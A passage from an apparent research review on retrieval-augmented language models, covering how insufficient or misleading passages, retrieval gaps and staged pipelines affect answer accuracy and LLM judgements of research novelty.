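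Joren and colleagues sorted questions in bulk by having Gemini 1.5 Pro label each context as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test examples. It labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions they used from MuSiQue, even though MuSiQue supplies its own supporting passages.

The models declined fewer questions when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is intended, since a model should stop declining once it has the answer. But the models also answered when the passages did not contain enough information. Google's open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient passages.

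That last comparison probably overstates the harm. Questions that the passages don't fully answer are likely to be harder than average, and a model that declines nearly every closed-book question has little chance to be wrong. All of these models also date from 2024. The general pattern is still informative because it appears when no passage is deliberately misleading and there is no conflict to detect.

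Models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Sometimes they supplied a missing link from memory, and sometimes the question was easy to guess, as with "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" A model can get about half of such two-way comparisons right by guessing, so a study of comparison tasks needs to check the evidence for each answer as well as whether the answer is correct.

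Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's confidence in its own answer. The system then withheld the answers judged most likely to be wrong. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2–10%, depending on the model and question set. The check runs outside the call that writes the answer, so designers can adjust how cautious the system is without retraining the answering model.

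Even when the passages contained enough information to answer the question, the models gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Some of these apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the reference answers, but in other cases the models failed to combine facts that were all in the passages.

### Noticing a contradiction

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model answers more carefully when it detects that its sources disagree. The researchers used six scripted conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. The system retrieved five documents on each of four turns and kept the earlier ones in the context. The researchers planted misleading content in the collection and controlled the turns on which it could appear. On the third turn the user asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and on the fourth the user asked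 for a recommendation.

Small language models did most of the study's roughly 50,000 gradings, and they labeled answers dangerous about three times as often as people did. The human labels, which cover 450 pairs of responses, are a better guide. For each of four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, people judged the final recommendation dangerous about equally often whether or not the model had acknowledged the contradiction one turn earlier, with a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points.

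This negative result is useful but not very precise. The human raters found few dangerous recommendations (15% for Qwen2.5-7B and 6% for Mistral-7B), so a sample of this size could miss a moderate benefit from noticing the conflict. GPT-4o rarely failed under the ordinary prompt. Even the strict automatic grader rated no more than 0.5% of its final recommendations as dangerous.

In the typical failure, the model mentioned the conflicting evidence but still recommended the dangerous option. When Qwen2.5 models acknowledged a conflict, human raters judged 33% of the replies dangerous at 1.5 billion parameters, 54% at 7 billion, 77% at 14 billion and 91% at 32 billion. These percentages are based on small numbers of replies, so they are at most weak evidence that the problem worsens with model size.

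Yu and colleagues suspect that the models detect the conflict internally but that their output doesn't reflect it. In support, they report that Qwen2.5-7B's relative attention to words like "however" and "conflicting" was two to four times as high when its recommendation was dangerous. If the automatic graders supplied the labels for this analysis, grading errors may explain some of this pattern. The graders tended to misclassify careful discussion of a risk as endorsement of it, and careful discussion naturally focuses on conflicting evidence.

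Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty reduced the human-rated danger from 15% to 8% without increasing needless refusals. Asking it to reconcile the evidence first helped less and made it refuse more. This suggests that, in a staged pipeline, a step that only flags conflicts may achieve little. The judge also needs instructions for handling a flag, such as returning "conflicting evidence" unless one side has a better source.

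### When the evidence never arrives

In the experiments on distractors and false passages, researchers mostly chose which passages the model received. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) included the search step in their test and found that missing evidence often did more damage than anything in the passages.

One experiment used 609 news articles and 2,255 questions that each need two to four facts, usually from different articles. The top ten chunks from the search contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but all the needed facts for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from the top ten chunks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash answered 44%. When the models instead received every needed article in full, shuffled with 20 others, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%.

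This seems to conflict with DeR², where a handful of distractors lowered most models' scores by several points. Here the models read about 240,000 characters of mostly irrelevant text and did well. The most likely reason is that the 20 extra articles were a random sample, while the annotators of DeR² picked papers close to the question. Lee and colleagues likewise found lookalike documents far more harmful than random ones. The DeR² questions are also much harder.

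The 26–34 point gap between the two conditions reflects more than the effect of reading retrieved chunks, because one condition also had to search 609 articles while the other started with the right ones. With 200 chunks instead of ten, the search returned all the needed facts for 90% of the sample, and the three models came within 8–12 points of their scores with full articles. The facts still missing could explain most of that difference. They explain less of the 14.5-point gap that remained for the open model GLM-5.2 on a larger sample of 200 questions, so the near-miss chunks or the loss of surrounding text probably mattered too.

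The claim that reading isn't the bottleneck also holds only for the final answer. With every needed article present, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a correct answer and cited all the supporting lines on 28% of the questions, and Sonnet 4.5 did so on 8%. Given ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, although the chunks held complete evidence for only 28% of them. It must have filled gaps from memory or guessed, and 21 of the 50 questions were comparisons, which tend to be easy to guess.

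A second test by Banerjee and colleagues compared giving models full scientific papers with giving them paragraphs retrieved from the same eleven papers. On questions the papers could answer, five recent models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher (out of 1) with the full papers than with the best set of retrieved paragraphs. They declined to answer 21–40% of these questions with the retrieved paragraphs and 13–18% with the full papers. On the 12 questions the papers couldn't answer, where declining was correct, GPT-5 scored 0.08 with the full papers and 0.58 with one of the retrieved versions. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Google's finding that more text makes a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't.

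Some evidence was missing because most questions identified a paper only by its author or a few words of its title, and the paragraphs in the search index contained neither. Simply adding the paper's title to each paragraph before indexing raised the share of questions with complete evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%, and all five models tested then gave better answers. Adding a separate judge instead would not have fixed this problem, because the judge would have received the same incomplete evidence.

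### Why knowing the cause does not settle the remedy

These experiments give good reason to believe that passages affect verdicts. In the best comparisons, the question, model and instructions stay fixed, and adding distractors or swapping in a falsehood still changes the answers. But nearly all of these experiments vary what enters a one-step pipeline, so they don't show whether a staged one would do better with the same passages.

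In DeR², replacing the documents with a short list of concepts raises the average score from 51.2% to 75.4%. This 24-point gain is closer to an upper limit on what a staged pipeline could gain than to an estimate of what it would gain. The annotators knew the solution when they wrote each list and included only the concepts the solution uses, so the model learns from the list which concepts matter as well as what they are. A real extraction step would have to find those concepts in the same documents, among the same distractors. If the same model does the extraction, the distractors may mislead it in the same way at that earlier step.

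Accurate extraction also preserves any false claims in the passages. One model in the clean-and-misleading study gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 86 billion from memory and 97 billion after reading false passages. A perfect extract of those passages would still have included the false figure.

The remedy proposed by Jin and colleagues comes closest to testing separation, because it keeps the model's closed-book answer away from the passages. Their system runs the model under three kinds of prompt: the ordinary prompt, one that tells the model to follow a selected snippet of the context, and a closed-book version. It combines the resulting probabilities for each possible next token v:

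p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) · (p_context(v) / p_memory(v))^λ

A positive λ moves the answer toward the passage, a negative λ moves it toward memory, and λ shrinks to zero when the two agree. If the closed-book answer is much more likely, the system uses it without blending. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method raised accuracy on the misleading NQ-Swap passages from 42.0% to 77.0%, and on CounterFact from 36.0% to 89.4%. On the three sets with accurate passages, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 6.4 points.

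So it can be useful to have an answer the model generated without seeing the passages. But the system was designed to favour memory when the user wanted the truth, and in the conflicting questions the passage was wrong and memory was often right. When memory is out of date, as in the PayPal case, the same design would favour the old answer over an accurate page. The method also changes how the model generates each token, so its gains don't show what would happen if a separate judge read the evidence afresh.

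To show that, an experiment would have to give the same model identical passages, once in a single call and once through separate steps, with the same total amount of reasoning. Any difference would then come from the separation.

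## A test case: models that judge whether an idea is new

Checking whether a research idea is new consists almost entirely of searching for the closest earlier work and comparing the two to decide how much of the idea that work already contains. Systems that generate research ideas use such checks to choose which ideas to pursue, and researchers use them to rate what the systems produce. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this with and without retrieved papers. The retrieved papers turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. But in the case the team examined most closely, the papers corrected slightly more verdicts than they spoiled, and a purpose-built checker that worked in stages did worse than a plain prompt with no search.

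### Labels from peer reviews

The researchers needed ideas that reviewers had already judged for novelty, so they used the 2026 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the passages where reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with an average rating in the top tenth of its subject area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions, including rejection and a rating in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. A human annotator checked 50 of the extracted passages and agreed with Claude's reading on 47.

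Using ratings this way makes the groups easier to tell apart, but it also ties novelty to general quality, so a judge might score well just by recognising good papers. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) shows that this can happen. Scores from a system called RAG-Novelty agreed fairly well with reviewers' novelty scores for earlier ICLR papers (a rank correlation of 0.69). They agreed about as well (0.68) when the system was given the material retrieved for another paper chosen at random. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone.

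In practice, these judges mostly assess ideas written by models. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore built a second set that keeps the 154 novel papers but replaces the less novel ones with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only a subject area and a request for a novel idea. They assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea it was paired with. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including 25 pairs that the best judge had got wrong.

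Six models served as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. They read abstracts with the experimental results removed. In the single-idea format, the judge decided in three calls whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the majority answer was the verdict. In the paired format, the judge chose the more novel of two ideas in six calls, three with each idea listed first, and an even split counted as a tie.

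In the retrieval condition, the judge also received five abstracts of related work for each idea. To find them, Opus 4.6 listed the idea's main contributions and wrote five search queries, and the search kept the best result for each query. The search included only papers from before March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline. This excluded the idea's own preprint, but also any close precursor from those six months. The judge read the abstracts and gave its verdict in the same call, which makes this a one-step pipeline.

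### What five abstracts changed

The score for single ideas is macro-F1. For each label, precision P is the share of ideas given that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of ideas deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "novel" and the F1 for "not novel". It penalises a judge that overuses one label. If the two groups are the same size, a judge that calls everything "not novel" is right half the time, but its macro-F1 is only 33%, the average of 67% for "not novel" and 0% for "novel". For pairs, the score below is accuracy, with a tie counting as half right.

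The table gives each judge's score without and with the five abstracts on the set that includes generated ideas.

| Judge | Single ideas (macro-F1) | Pairs (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 → 67.6 | 57.1 → 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 → 76.6 | 72.1 → 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 → 89.2 | 88.0 → 88.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 → 73.0 | 66.6 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 → 69.7 | 77.3 → 77.6 |
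| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 → 72.5 | 80.5 → 76.3 |

When all the ideas were human-written, the abstracts raised the single-idea scores of GPT-5.4 by 6.0 points, Opus 4.5 by 5.8 and GPT-5.2 by 2.3. They lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 by 0.3 and GPT-5.1 by 2.4. On pairs of ideas, the changes for these five judges ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.3.

Five of these 22 changes were statistically significant, and all five were gains. The largest were for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on pairs with generated ideas, partly because they tied less often. Opus 4.6, the best judge on that set, hardly improved on it. On this evidence, retrieval helps some judges and does little for others. But it significantly lowered some scores when other models wrote the generated ideas, so the result isn't entirely stable.

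The retrieval prompt also redefined novelty as originality "in relation to the provided related work", as well as adding abstracts, and these judges are very sensitive to wording. In one paired test without retrieval, the prompt included a statement that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 93.5% of the time, counting ties as wrong. Without that statement it scored 40.9%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Since wording can have an effect this large, a gain or loss of a few points could easily come from the new definition instead of the abstracts.

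### How correct verdicts became wrong

When GPT-5.4 judged single ideas on the set that includes generated ones, retrieval turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones, yet macro-F1 rose. The published F1 scores for each label are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. Without the retrieved abstracts, GPT-5.4 accepted 70 of the 154 novel ideas and none of the generated ones. With them, it accepted 81 novel ideas and 8 generated ones. Retrieval must therefore have corrected 25 verdicts, while the 22 it made wrong were 14 novel ideas that GPT-5.4 now rejected and 8 generated ideas that it now accepted.

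Some of these flips may be due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same verdict twice. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore considered only ideas where all three calls were right without retrieval and all three were wrong with it. They read the judge's reasoning for ten of these, five novel and five generated, and found three patterns.

Sometimes a single similar earlier paper decided the verdict. One paper was about how a hallucination about an image can start in one AI agent and grow as other agents build on it. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 judged both the problem and the proposed remedy original, and a reviewer had praised the new setting. The search then returned a 2024 paper on a similar snowballing effect in vision-language models. After reading its abstract, GPT-5.4 treated the move to several agents as a minor variation and rejected the idea.

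In other cases the judge matched each component of an idea to a different paper. One submission combined two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Working from memory, GPT-5.4 identified both methods as existing but called the combination "a genuinely new synthesis". Given abstracts that covered the methods separately, it called the same idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The abstracts didn't show that anybody had combined the methods before, but the judge gave the combination less credit.

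The errors on generated ideas went in the opposite direction, because the model relied on the retrieved work instead of its prior knowledge. One idea was to learn representations of taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first judged it to be a broad combination of known parts. When given five abstracts for comparison, it rated the idea novel because none of them covered the whole proposal. The model treated the lack of a match in the search results as proof that no such work existed, even though its first answer, made without searching, was correct.

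The instruction may be part of the problem. A judge told to assess originality relative to five papers is arguably following that instruction when it reports that none of them contains the idea.

Ten selected cases from one judge can show how retrieval causes errors, but not how often each kind occurs. The reasoning a model writes may also differ from what produced its verdict.

Separating the steps might not have prevented these errors. A judge in a fresh context with the same five abstracts and the same definition could make all of them. A stage that breaks the idea into parts and finds a source for each might even encourage component matching, unless a later step checks whether anyone had combined the parts.

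### Two purpose-built judges lose to a plain prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two systems designed for this task. One is the Idea Novelty Checker, from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025). A model turns the idea into keyword and title queries, and the system also searches for snippets of papers that resemble the whole idea. It keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings (lists of numbers an encoder produces to represent text) are most similar to the idea's. A reranker then picks ten by comparing their purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application with the idea's. A separate model call reads those ten abstracts, along with examples labelled by experts, and gives the verdict. The system is at degree 2 on the scale of separation because the judge still reads raw passages.

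The other is the novelty judge from AI-Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to finished paper. This model searches and judges in a single process. According to the prompt in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it sees the top ten abstracts for each query, can search over several rounds, and may stop whenever it is ready to decide. It should call the idea novel if it has found no significantly overlapping paper after sufficient searching.

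Their baseline was the cheapest of the plain prompted judges, which used low reasoning effort and no retrieval, and took a majority vote over three calls. The figures are macro-F1 scores for single ideas.

| Judge | Opus 4.6, all human-written | Opus 4.6, some generated | GPT-5.4, all human-written | GPT-5.4, some generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.9 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56.0 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
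| AI-Scientist | 65.2 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 48.1 |

The plain prompt won every comparison, by 8 to 29 points, and cost up to 32 times less. A single plain call with high reasoning effort also beat both systems each time, so the vote doesn't explain the result. Shahid is an author of both papers, so this was not a hostile test of the Idea Novelty Checker.

This complicates the case for separating search from judgment, but it doesn't show that combining them works better. With Opus 4.6, the searching agent beat the staged checker by 9 to 13 points, while with GPT-5.4 the staged checker won by about 4. The two systems also differ in their prompts, examples and searches, so even a consistent winner wouldn't have shown that separation caused the difference.

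A larger problem is each system's threshold for novelty. The counts here are again derived from the published scores. Of the 299 human-written ideas, 154 were labelled novel. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the Idea Novelty Checker called 257 novel and AI-Scientist called 37 novel. With Opus 4.6, AI-Scientist called 223 novel. The Idea Novelty Checker defines an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or combines these in a unique way. Nearly any idea can pass that test. The AI-Scientist prompt asks for a harsh critic, and GPT-5.4 seems to have followed this instruction much more strictly than Opus 4.6 did. Rearranging the steps would not fix errors of this kind.

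The plain prompt may also have had unfair advantages. Its definition of novelty was written for a top conference, which is also where the labels came from. If judges can recognise strong papers from their abstracts, as RAG-Novelty apparently did, they can do well on the human-written set without any information about earlier work.

Weak retrieval could also explain the small gains, so Sternlicht and colleagues built a stronger searching agent. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges, at a very high reasoning setting and with no limit on the number of searches. On the set with generated ideas, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 (78 on the scale of the table). Opus 4.6 with five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Better searching alone is therefore unlikely to fix these judges. But the researchers did not run GPT-5.6 Sol without search, so the result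 doesn't show whether searching helped or harmed that model.

### Does the search deliver the decisive paper?

Shahid and colleagues tested their Idea Novelty Checker by removing or replacing parts of its search while keeping the model that gave the verdict the same. They used 58 ideas known not to be new, 45 of them from published papers on language processing. They found that the verdicts depended heavily on which papers the search supplied.

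| How the system chose the ten papers | Correctly called "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Full system, reranking by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application | 89.66% |
| Reranking by general relevance instead | 13.79% |
| Embedding filter, no reranker | 10.34% |
| Snippet search alone | 8.62% |
| Keyword search alone | 5.17% |

Missing papers could explain this pattern, but the drop is surprisingly large. Replacing the reranker changed only about two of the ten papers on average, yet the number of correct verdicts fell from 52 to 8. It would be worth knowing which papers made the difference.

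None of the 58 ideas was novel, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The ablation therefore can't show whether better retrieval also makes the system reject novel ideas. It also doesn't predict how well the checker works on other test sets. In the later test with Opus 4.6, the full system rejected only 40 of the 145 papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. Reviewers often call a paper derivative when it combines known parts, and such a paper may have no single close match to retrieve.

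Shahid and colleagues also compared the judging prompts alone, giving each one the same ten papers for 32 ideas, which is closer to a fair test of the judging step. Agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.59 for their prompt and 0.05 for AI-Scientist's. But the AI-Scientist prompt gave no decision on 18 of the 32 ideas, and the experts who labelled the ideas had also written the examples in the higher-scoring prompt.

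When the stages are separate, researchers can also insert papers before the system judges novelty. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes this option for the Idea Novelty Checker. Liu and Zhai tested several other systems this way, adding an exact copy of a paper to the collection of earlier work and checking whether the system then rated the paper less novel. AI-Scientist's estimate fell for 70% of papers, compared with 50% expected by chance. RAG-Novelty's fell for 28% and stayed the same for most papers.

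OpenNovelty, which extracts a paper's claims and compares each one with candidate papers, did much better. In tests on 100 papers, it traced every exact copy, 96–100% of paraphrased copies, and 76–78% of cases where the researchers had scattered the paper's claims across several others. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered collections. These results are encouraging for staged comparison, but Liu and Zhai scored OpenNovelty on whether it identified the planted text, and the other systems on whether a score changed. AI-Scientist's judge also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. And a planted copy is much easier to recognise than the partial overlaps that reviewers argue about.

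### Judging several ideas in one context

The other ideas under review can affect a novelty verdict, as retrieved papers can. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind published computer science papers and had models write five alternatives from the same background reading. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3, first in separate calls and then with the human question and its five alternatives together. A model won if both judges scored its best question above the human one.

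GPT-5.5's win rate on non-obviousness rose from 27.2% with separate scoring to 49.1% in the shared context. Its loss rate hardly changed (from 13.7% to 14.1%), so nearly all the new wins had been ties. A four-point scale produces many ties when a judge sees one question at a time, and seeing the questions together led the judges to break ties in the model's favour.

Human experts disagreed with the result. Two experts judged 50 sets of questions without knowing the sources. One preferred the human question in 39 sets and the other in 28. With all the questions in one context, Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 41 of the 50 sets, and DeepSeek did in 26. The experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their preference isn't a firm standard. Still, the shared context seems to have made the model judges more decisive without making them more accurate. This supports scoring items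 separately, but it is little evidence about separating retrieval from judgement, since nothing was retrieved in either condition.

Judges can also fail at the last step, when they turn a reasonable analysis into a verdict. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave six proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, research ideas with their related work and asked them to rate each idea's novelty on a five-level scale. The models' explanations covered most of the points that human experts had raised, but their ratings clustered on the middle levels. The ratings were usually only about one level off, but the best macro-F1 was 17.1%, when picking levels at random could reach about 20%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the level from the internal activity of smaller open models at the end of their reasoning, and it reached up to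 25.2%. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from learning how reviewers use the scale.

That preference for the middle also weakens *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) as a test of dividing up the judgement. Its system gathered and compared the evidence before any scoring began. Then either a single call scored the paper from 1 to 5, or four roles did: one argued for low novelty, one argued for high, a judge chose a score, and a critic could ask for one revision. With four roles, the average error on 50 papers fell from 1.48 to 1.26 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.22 to 1.16 with a Qwen3 model. But the single-call prompt favoured a 3 over an extreme score when the evidence was mixed, while the four-role judge had instructions not to default to 3 and saw example cards for the scale. There were ten papers at each level, so answering 3 every time would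 have given an average error of 1.20, lower than three of the four results.

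## Ablations that merge, remove or imitate the separate steps

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, merge it with another or replace it with filler, then rerun the same questions. Ablations test the effect of separate steps more directly than experiments that vary the passages, because they can keep the passages the same while changing how the steps are arranged. Most of the ablations below favour some form of separation. But a plain instruction often achieves much of the gain, some separations lowered accuracy, and none of the studies merges search with comparison while holding everything else equal.

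### Five steps for a suspect passage

Context-Driven Decomposition, the procedure that Chen and colleagues devised, has a model work through five steps before it answers a question from a retrieved passage:

1. State the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Check whether the two answers differ.
4. If they do, find the premise behind the conflict and judge whether it violates established history or science.
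5. Resolve the conflict and give the final answer.

The passage is still in the model's context at step 2 and can influence its "own" answer, so this is only degree 1 on the scale of separation.

The test used 2,250 examples drawn equally from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). Each example had its original passage and a version that a model had altered by swapping an entity, shifting a date, introducing a contradiction or adding distracting evidence. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the altered passages.

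| Method | Entity swap | Contradiction | Date shift | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Standard RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Instruction to check for conflict | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| All five steps | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

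The five steps beat standard RAG by 15.1 points, but simply instructing the model to use the passage and override it where it conflicts with established facts gains 10.5 of those points. The decomposition itself adds the other 4.6, nearly all on entity swaps and contradictions, where there is one false statement to find. On the other two kinds of alteration, the differences are within the margin of error.

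Standard RAG scored 18 points higher with altered passages than the model did with no passage. Many of the altered passages must therefore still have contained useful evidence, which makes this a milder test than "2,250 misleading passages" might suggest.

Gemini also generated the alterations it was then tested on, which could bias the result. Three Claude models gained less from the five steps. Haiku 4.5 rose from 79.0% to 81.2%, Sonnet 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.6% and Opus 4.6 from 79.4% to 82.0%. The published comparison for Claude omits the plain instruction, which might have done as well.

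### Taking steps out and putting empty ones in

Gemini's average fell from 78.1% to 66.0% without the comparison at step 3, and to 65.1% without step 4, which isolates the conflicting premise. Both reduced versions did worse than the plain instruction. On date shifts and distracting evidence they averaged about 57%, 12 points below standard RAG. Explicit comparison therefore seems to matter a good deal once a model is following this procedure, but leaving out a step can produce worse results than using no procedure at all.

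Chen and colleagues tested whether the five steps help only because the model writes more before it answers. They wrote a sham version of equal length, with five empty steps such as restating the question and listing the entities. It scored 40.1%, so extra text alone evidently doesn't produce the gain.

The size of the drop is suspicious, though, because the sham did worse than the model did with no passage, and it is hard to see why restating a question would make a model lose information it had been given. Chen and colleagues warn that some of the sham outputs may have been in a format that the scoring program couldn't parse, and they didn't measure how often that happened. A formatting problem may also have lowered the score in another of their tests. When they cut the five-step reasoning off after step 2 and forced an answer, accuracy fell to 32.6%, and they suspect that the model couldn't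 reach the tag that marks a final answer.

### The cost on accurate passages

With the original passages, the five steps lowered Gemini's accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. The harmonic mean of its scores on the original and altered passages was nearly the same for standard RAG (72.3%) and the five steps (72.2%).

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many passages are bad. If f is the share of altered passages, the five steps come out ahead when

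15.1 f > 17.7 (1 − f),

that is, when f is more than about 0.54. A collection in which over half the passages contain planted errors would be unusual outside a test.

The loss probably comes from step 2. Gemini's closed-book answers were wrong more often than right on these questions, and the procedure gives each one a chance to override an accurate passage. The model then has to choose between the two sources, and writing both answers down doesn't show which is correct.

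The five steps can be run only when a conflict seems likely. Chen and colleagues had Gemini score how strongly each passage contradicted its current answer, and sent the high-scoring cases through the full procedure. On the altered passages, this selected 30% of cases and scored 68.5%. Sending a random 30% would have scored about 67.5%, so the detector contributed almost nothing. The selective version needs roughly half the computation of the full one (1.6 times standard RAG instead of 3).

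The paper's most striking result comes from a harsher test on 500 TruthfulQA questions, where the only passage provided for each question stated the most common misconception about its subject. Standard RAG got 15.0% right, compared with 62.0% for the five steps. The test had no closed-book run, and the reported comparison leaves out the plain instruction to check for conflict. That instruction produced about 70% of the gain on the 2,250 altered passages, so it might well account for much of the gain here. The test is also a worst case by design, since a real search would usually return other passages too.

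### Do the written steps control the answer?

A model can write out a comparison and then base its answer on something else. To check for this, Chen and colleagues inserted a false line into the reasoning, "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists", and made the model answer from there. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0% with the five steps, but only from 63.7% to 61.1% with ordinary chain-of-thought.

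The inserted line is partly an instruction, so a model might follow it even if it had not been relying on its notes. Even so, the three Claude models reacted very differently. Their accuracy with the five steps ranged from 3% higher to 7% lower, relative to their accuracy without the inserted line. The procedure made Claude somewhat more accurate, but apparently not because Claude based its answers on the steps it wrote. The gain could come from longer output or from the prompt's hint that a passage may be false.

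This matters to anyone auditing a one-step pipeline by reading its reasoning. The written comparison seems to be a fair guide to the verdict with Gemini, but may not be with Claude. Separate calls offer more control because a judge that receives only the extracted answers, and not the passage, can base its verdict only on those answers and its own memory.

### The same instructions in one call or several

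The cleanest ablation that merges steps comes from a task without passages. *Let Androids Dream* (Zhang and Niu, 2025) presents a system for interpreting visual metaphors, in which a model picks the meaning of a cartoon, poster or meme from six options. The model first describes the image, then in a separate call condenses the description into seven keywords covering emotion, subject and rhetorical devices. In a final call, it reasons from the image, the description and the keywords together.

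Any gain from separating the steps could come from better instructions, so Zhang and Niu also tested the same instructions in a single call with the same cap on output length. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged the results over three runs.

| Version | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| All instructions in one call | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Separate stages | 54.7% | 44.0% |

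The special instructions did no better than ordinary chain-of-thought in one call, but gained 11.4 points in English and 2 in Chinese when split into separate stages. The whole set has only 100 questions, so if half are in each language, as the scores suggest, the gains come to about six questions in English and one in Chinese. The staged version may also simply have produced longer output, since an equal cap on length doesn't guarantee equal length.

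Zhang and Niu also separated the effect of search from the effect of an extra stage. They added a stage that asks five background questions about the image. When the model answered these from memory, English accuracy rose by only 2 points, to 56.7%. When it could also search the web, accuracy reached 64%. Most of the gain therefore came from new information. If they had only compared the full system with a single closed-book call, they would have credited that gain to the staging.

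In Bu and colleagues' arithmetic pipeline, by contrast, splitting the task into stages lowered accuracy. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but it may matter that Zhang and Niu's final stage still receives the original image and so can correct a poor description, whereas each of Bu and colleagues' stages received only the previous stage's output.

### Writing down what the model knows before it reads

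*FaithfulRAG* avoids the weakness in step 2 of Context-Driven Decomposition. Before the model receives any passage, it lists the knowledge the question requires, writes a short account from memory and extracts separate facts from that account. A program then selects the chunks of retrieved text most similar to those facts. The model answers from the selected chunks, judges whether they are reliable and sufficient, and brings in the rest of the text if they aren't.

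The goal, however, is the opposite of Chen and colleagues'. In two of the four test sets, the passage contains a wrong entity in place of the correct one, and the model scores a point for giving that wrong entity as its answer. A higher score on these two sets means more context compliance.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the full system averaged 81.9% over the four sets, compared with 67.0% when the same model read the whole text in the ordinary way. The ablations removed or replaced parts of the full system.

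| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.9% |
| No list of required knowledge | 80.8% |
| No account written from memory | 80.0% |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought in place of the structured reasoning | 76.0% |
| Key facts marked in the text in place of the thinking stage | 75.2% |
| Thinking and reasoning both removed | 59.8% |

The last version puts the selected chunks in front of the full text. It scored 7 points below the plain model, so selecting and repeating relevant text hurt performance when no later step evaluated it. Most of the system's benefit seems to come from the stage that determines how to use the evidence.

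In the second and third rows, the model still writes either the list or the account without seeing a passage, so the small losses there don't show how much it matters that the model records its knowledge before reading. The decisive test would let the model write the same facts with the passage in view, but the published ablations don't include one.

Unlike the five-step procedure, *FaithfulRAG* did not lower scores on unaltered passages. It scored 85.3% on MuSiQue and 96.6% on SQuAD, compared with 84% and 95.2% for the plain model. Its task is easier in this respect because it should always end up following the passage, so it never has to work out which passages are false. Context-Driven Decomposition does have to work this out, and loses its accuracy there.

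### Hiding the draft from the checker

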